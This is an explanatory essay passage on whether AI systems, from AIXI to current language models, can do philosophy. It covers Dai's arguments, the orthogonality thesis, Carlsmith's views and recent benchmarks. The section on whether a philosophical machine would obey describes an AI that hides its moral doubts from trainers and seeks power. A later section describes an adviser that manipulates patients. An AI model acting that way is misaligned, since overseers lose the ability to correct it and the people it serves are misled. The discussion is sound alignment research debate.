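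Dai explained why it would be difficult to avoid the theory by training a machine to imitate philosophers. He divided their reasoning into three parts: they propose new ideas and arguments, evaluate existing ones, and gradually change how they do both as they read and think. A machine might learn to evaluate, because people can supply many examples of arguments and verdicts. There are far fewer examples of people proposing important new ideas, and nobody can directly observe the changes in a philosopher's mind.

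Training only the evaluator and having a computer search for the argument it scores highest can fail even if the evaluator is almost always right. Suppose the evaluator wrongly gives a perfect score to one bad argument in 10,000, and no good argument gets a perfect score. A search through a million bad arguments will find about a hundred with perfect scores, and it will return one of them. The evaluator's usual accuracy matters less as the computer searches more arguments, because the search is more likely to find one that is wrongly given a perfect score.

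A more hopeful commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophy, then checking them against each other and against human reasoning that the builders had held back. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, that would be some reason to trust them. Dai answered that the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had yet thought of, so nobody would know to test for them.

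Another commenter thought that a Bayesian agent could reproduce at least one part of philosophy, the sense of being confused. After a coin has landed heads a thousand times, the agent is almost certain that it always will. If the coin then lands tails, the agent's probabilities spread over many hypotheses, and this spread could act as a signal to explore. This works when the true hypothesis is among those the agent already considers, but otherwise the probabilities may not spread at all.

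### Trusting a computation nobody can specify

A commenter on Porter's post about consciousness, *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology*, rejected the idea of having an AI answer a philosophical question that its builders can't answer themselves. He accepted that this was possible in principle, but argued that the builders would have no good reason to believe the output.

Most hard computing problems are hard because they take too many steps. To find out whether a very large number is prime, someone can define "prime" exactly, write a program and trust the result before seeing it. The commenter argued that philosophical problems are different because "we don't know what procedure will output the right answer". If we knew the procedure, it would probably need so little computing that we could carry it out ourselves. He asked readers to imagine a program that needs a thousand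 years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

Another reader asked how likely it was that a single procedure could solve all philosophical problems. The commenter replied, "Very low, of course", but added that a single procedure had turned out to solve all empirical problems, which must once have looked just as varied. The questioner remained pessimistic, because each step forward in philosophy seemed to uncover more problems and nobody had a good way to check that it was a step forward.

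This objection is strong against a program written from scratch but weaker against an accurate copy of a human philosopher, because people already trust one another's reasoning without being able to specify it. However, the black-box approach requires people to trust the copy in conditions that no philosopher has experienced, such as a thousand years inside a simulation.

### Does rationality bring philosophical ability with it?

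If any sufficiently rational agent were also good at philosophy, engineers would not have to build that ability separately, and AIXI's lack of it would seem peculiar to AIXI. Alex Zhu, who wrote *My take on agent foundations* under the name zhukeepa, suggested something close to this in a 2018 exchange with Dai.

Zhu thought that rationality, philosophical ability and an understanding of philosophy "blur into each other", so that enough of one gives you the others. He compared philosophy to science, with people's intuitions as its sparse and noisy data. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, began with several properties that rational choice ought to have and showed that maximising expected utility satisfies them. On this view, people make slow progress in philosophy mainly because words confuse them. Zhu suspected that a sufficiently rational AI wouldn't have this problem, and found it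 hard to imagine such an AI getting confused about theology.

Dai found this plausible but didn't think Zhu's arguments established it. He pointed out that someone might discover an algorithm for philosophy and be unable to run it efficiently. He also asked where the intuitions come from. People's intuitions differ, and having good ones seems to be an important part of philosophical ability, but the rules of rational inference don't supply them, just as Bayes's rule doesn't supply AIXI with a good prior.

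Dai's other example, which concerns motivation, is a simple robot that fires a laser at anything blue and has a philosophy module connected only to a loudspeaker. The module might work out and announce exactly what rational action requires, but the robot would keep shooting at blue things. This machine has philosophical ability and little power, yet it is still dangerous to anyone wearing blue. AIXI would be in a similar position if a philosopher rewarded it for good papers.

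### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is true, an agent won't become kind merely by becoming more intelligent. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong uses AIXI in his first argument for a narrower version of the thesis.

Designers can turn any measurable goal, such as curing patients or making paperclips, into a reward signal for AIXI. The numbers in the reward channel would differ, but the equation would be the same, and AIXI would pursue either goal as effectively as possible. Armstrong then extends the argument to agents that could exist in our world. He imagines asking an AIXI-like agent to design the best physically possible machine for achieving its goal. The machine could exist even though the AIXI-like agent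 can't. Someone who thinks that no effective agent could have a certain goal must therefore also think that the AIXI-like agent would fail to design one with that goal.

His version excludes some goals. An agent that wants to be much less effective won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't get much done.

Armstrong describes AIXI as the best reward maximiser, up to a constant. Leike and Hutter later showed that this depends on the choice of reference machine. Armstrong's argument still holds, because it requires only one suitable machine for each goal. A more serious limitation is that the argument covers only measurable goals. Turning "relieve pain" into a reward signal requires deciding what counts as pain, and Armstrong sets such difficulties aside.

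Dai objected to Armstrong's conclusion that convergence on a few goals is very unlikely. He raised the possibility that an agent can't improve itself beyond some level without philosophical ability, and that this ability also leads it to change its goals. The agents we know about fit that pattern, since human beings sometimes use philosophical argument to improve their decision theory and to choose goals, while animals and Bayesian maximisers do neither. Philosophers also tend to dislike anything arbitrary, and an ideal philosopher might conclude that every goal is arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain.

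Armstrong replied that he couldn't see why philosophical ability should lead different agents to the same goal. Some systems of mathematical axioms are inferior because they contain contradictions, but it doesn't follow that one system is the best. He also thought that all the philosophical progress Dai had mentioned was about how to achieve goals, not which goals to have.

Another participant doubted that an agent needs philosophy to improve its decision theory, since a causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem can predict that a different rule would do better and adopt it. The reply was that the new rule would be a poor substitute, because it would still not let the agent cooperate with agents from before the change. The machine that AIXI might build to pay in counterfactual mugging has a similar limit.

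Armstrong is clearly right about AIXI itself, which can't change its goal. AIXI shows that great power without philosophical ability involves no contradiction. But because it has unlimited computing power, it never had to improve itself, so it can't show whether a real machine could get from modest beginnings to great power without acquiring that ability on the way, which was the question Dai raised.

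### Would a philosophical machine obey?

If Dai is right in guessing that agents with philosophical ability tend to question their goals, such an agent might question the goals its makers gave it. In December 2025, Dai argued that this creates a conflict between philosophical ability and alignment, which here means doing what people value or intend.

Philosophers disagree about what values are, so a good reasoner should be unsure too. Suppose an AI gives a 20% probability to the view that an objective morality exists and sometimes requires acting against what people want. The AI can't be sure that serving people is right. If its trainers penalise every sign of this doubt, the AI may learn to firmly believe that morality isn't objective, however good the opposing arguments are, or it may keep its doubts and hide them. Dai had hoped for AIs that were both aligned and good at philosophy, and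 this argument made him less hopeful, though he wasn't sure by how much.

The same argument casts doubt on the idea of a harmless philosopher. Dai thinks that people who are very unsure about morality should gather generally useful resources, avoid moral disasters and decide later what the resources are for. If an AI reasoned this way on its own behalf, its philosophical ability would give it a reason to seek power.

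One reply was to divide the work among different systems. Some could do philosophical research without a self whose interests they might apply it to. Others could use the results to plan for people or institutions, and the rest could be tools that follow instructions. This division resembles the module with a loudspeaker, except that people would be listening. The person who proposed the division wasn't sure whether some form of the conflict would return.

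Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks philosophy matters to alignment for a more ordinary reason. An AI will meet situations that nobody considered when teaching it words such as "honest", and deciding how a concept applies to a new case is a large part of what philosophers do. There may be no objectively correct way to extend our concepts. If so, we will want AIs to extend them roughly as we would, which is why Carlsmith calls this "human-like philosophy".

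He separates the capability to do this from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability eventually, since a superintelligence would know very well how people would extend their concepts. The harder problem is getting it to reason that way.

Carlsmith disagrees with Dai about how much people need to solve in advance. The AI Dai had in mind in 2013 had to be fit to run the universe, whereas Carlsmith would start with AIs that follow instructions and don't try to escape control, and use them to help with the harder philosophy later. An AI doesn't need a subtle theory of ethics to classify killing everyone as undesirable, and it can often ask when it is unsure about a difficult case. Its concept of honesty could even differ a little from ours, as long as the two agree in the cases that matter.

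Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. An adviser with no other power can still influence people through what it tells them. Suppose a medical adviser discovers that patients accept almost any treatment if the adviser mentions their children first. Whether this is manipulation or tact is a philosophical question, and the adviser will have acted on an answer many times before anyone studies it. Asking people won't help much if the way the adviser asks affects their answers. Carlsmith therefore thinks this problem may need to be solved before people begin to rely on advanced AIs.

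### Weak and strong competence

Part of this disagreement may come from using one name for two abilities. A participant in another forum discussion distinguished "weak philosophical competence" from the strong kind. The weak kind covers complicated questions that have empirical answers nobody can yet test, such as whether better-informed people would regard a certain action as terrible. The strong kind covers every philosophical question, including those that observation may never settle, such as what makes anything right or wrong.

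The participant expected AIs to develop the weak kind before they became strongly superhuman. The weak kind would be useful for many tasks, and engineers could select for it with practice problems whose answers they already knew. He made no such claim about the strong kind. By this standard, AIXI could have the weak kind, since with enough evidence it could learn to predict what informed people would say, but it would still lack the strong kind.

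*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) discusses a reason for optimism about both. Williamson, a philosopher and former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from each other. In his view, thousands of researchers make small contributions, using methods much like those of other fields. If he is right, AIs that can do science and mathematics should be able to do philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once. The post nevertheless considers Dai, who doubts that the same methods will work, more likely to be right.

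A commenter on the post asks why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its nature so much less well. The commenter points out that science has Solomonoff induction (the theory whose gaps cause AIXI's troubles) and mathematics has logic and set theory. These formal accounts are far from perfect, but philosophy has "nothing even remotely like them". The commenter thinks that understanding the nature of science and mathematics better also makes it easier to improve AIs at them.

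The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One argument is that people know some things they can't verify, such as that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with false traces of a past. Evolution didn't select people for philosophy, so a project aimed directly at philosophical ability might do better than evolution did.

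In one plan from the post, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach, until the AIs are somewhat better than the philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each grader can recognise reasoning better than its own. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best possible Kantian and the best possible utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case the grades would not show which was right.

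In another plan, which the post attributes to Carl Shulman, engineers would build several superintelligent AIs that give different weights to intuition, simplicity and fit with the data. They would test all of them on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put the philosophical questions to the one that did best. But if two of them scored 95% on everything testable and disagreed about whether uploads are conscious, the engineers couldn't use the tests to choose between them. Dai's 2013 worry about the order of events also applies, because the engineers would build superintelligences before asking them about ethics.

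In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether AIs' philosophical and strategic judgement will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. In mathematics, trainers can reward a model for every proof that passes a computer check, an advantage that philosophy lacks.

### Tests of language models

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) examines how well language models, the systems behind chatbots, judge philosophical arguments. Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models did better than smaller ones. For instance, GPT-5 ranked above GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 above Claude Opus 3. This pattern was not obvious in advance, because the text models learn from contains bad reasoning as well as good, and safety training might make them less willing to question widely accepted ideas.

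This is some evidence that models get better at judging arguments as their general capability improves. But a ranking doesn't show how good the best model is, and this one covers only evaluation, the part of Dai's three-part model that he thought a machine could most easily learn. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates and worse than doctoral students, but this is a personal impression, not a test result.

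*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Some are about attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Others test capability. In one, Alice is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the model must decide whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. The mask could help for the same reason that evidential agents decline to look inside the opaque box.

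The researchers measure how similar two models are by counting how often both choose the same answer to a question. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34.1% of the time. High agreement would not show that either model was right, since both could make the same mistakes.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests philosophy where it affects practical decisions. Two judges can read the same statutes and precedents and reach different judgments because they disagree about what law is. One of the paper's two tasks measures whether a model understands such views, and the other whether it can apply them in legal reasoning. Both tasks start from views that philosophers have already worked out, so a model could do well without noticing a fault in any of them.

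Researchers at Microsoft trained models to act more like Bayesian expected-utility maximisers in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), which covers 20 datasets. They first asked a model for the probabilities of some outcomes, then changed the utilities and the wording of the decision, but not the evidence. Suppose a model gives a pump a 30% chance of failing, and a repair costs $100. That estimate should stay the same whether a failure would cost $200 or $1,000, but the decision should change. At $200, the expected loss is $60, so the model should leave the pump alone. At $1,000, the expected loss is $300, so it should pay for the repair.

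Training made the models substantially more coherent, and in many situations the improvement carried over to subjects and wordings they had not practised on. The researchers also replaced some of the utilities with irrelevant text, and the models learned to recognise when they lacked the information to justify any action. This skill is useful for the hospital robot, which ought to stop when nobody has specified whether dolls count. But the researchers knew which information was missing because they had removed it themselves, and in an open philosophical problem nobody may know what is missing.

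We can't infer much from these results about what AIXI could do. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including philosophy, so a model that criticises the universal prior may be combining published criticisms. AIXI's equation also implies that no such criticism would change how AIXI chooses, whereas we have no comparable equation for predicting how a language model's conclusions will affect its later behaviour. Language models' successes in philosophy therefore don't refute Dai's claim about maximisers, nor do their failures confirm it.

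Language models are a weak test of Dai's guesses about why people can do philosophy. A system that learned to do it without anyone selecting for that skill would suggest that the ability is common among minds or a by-product of other abilities, but language models learned from people who already had it. A better test would be to train a model on text that contains no philosophy and see whether it ever began to question its own methods.
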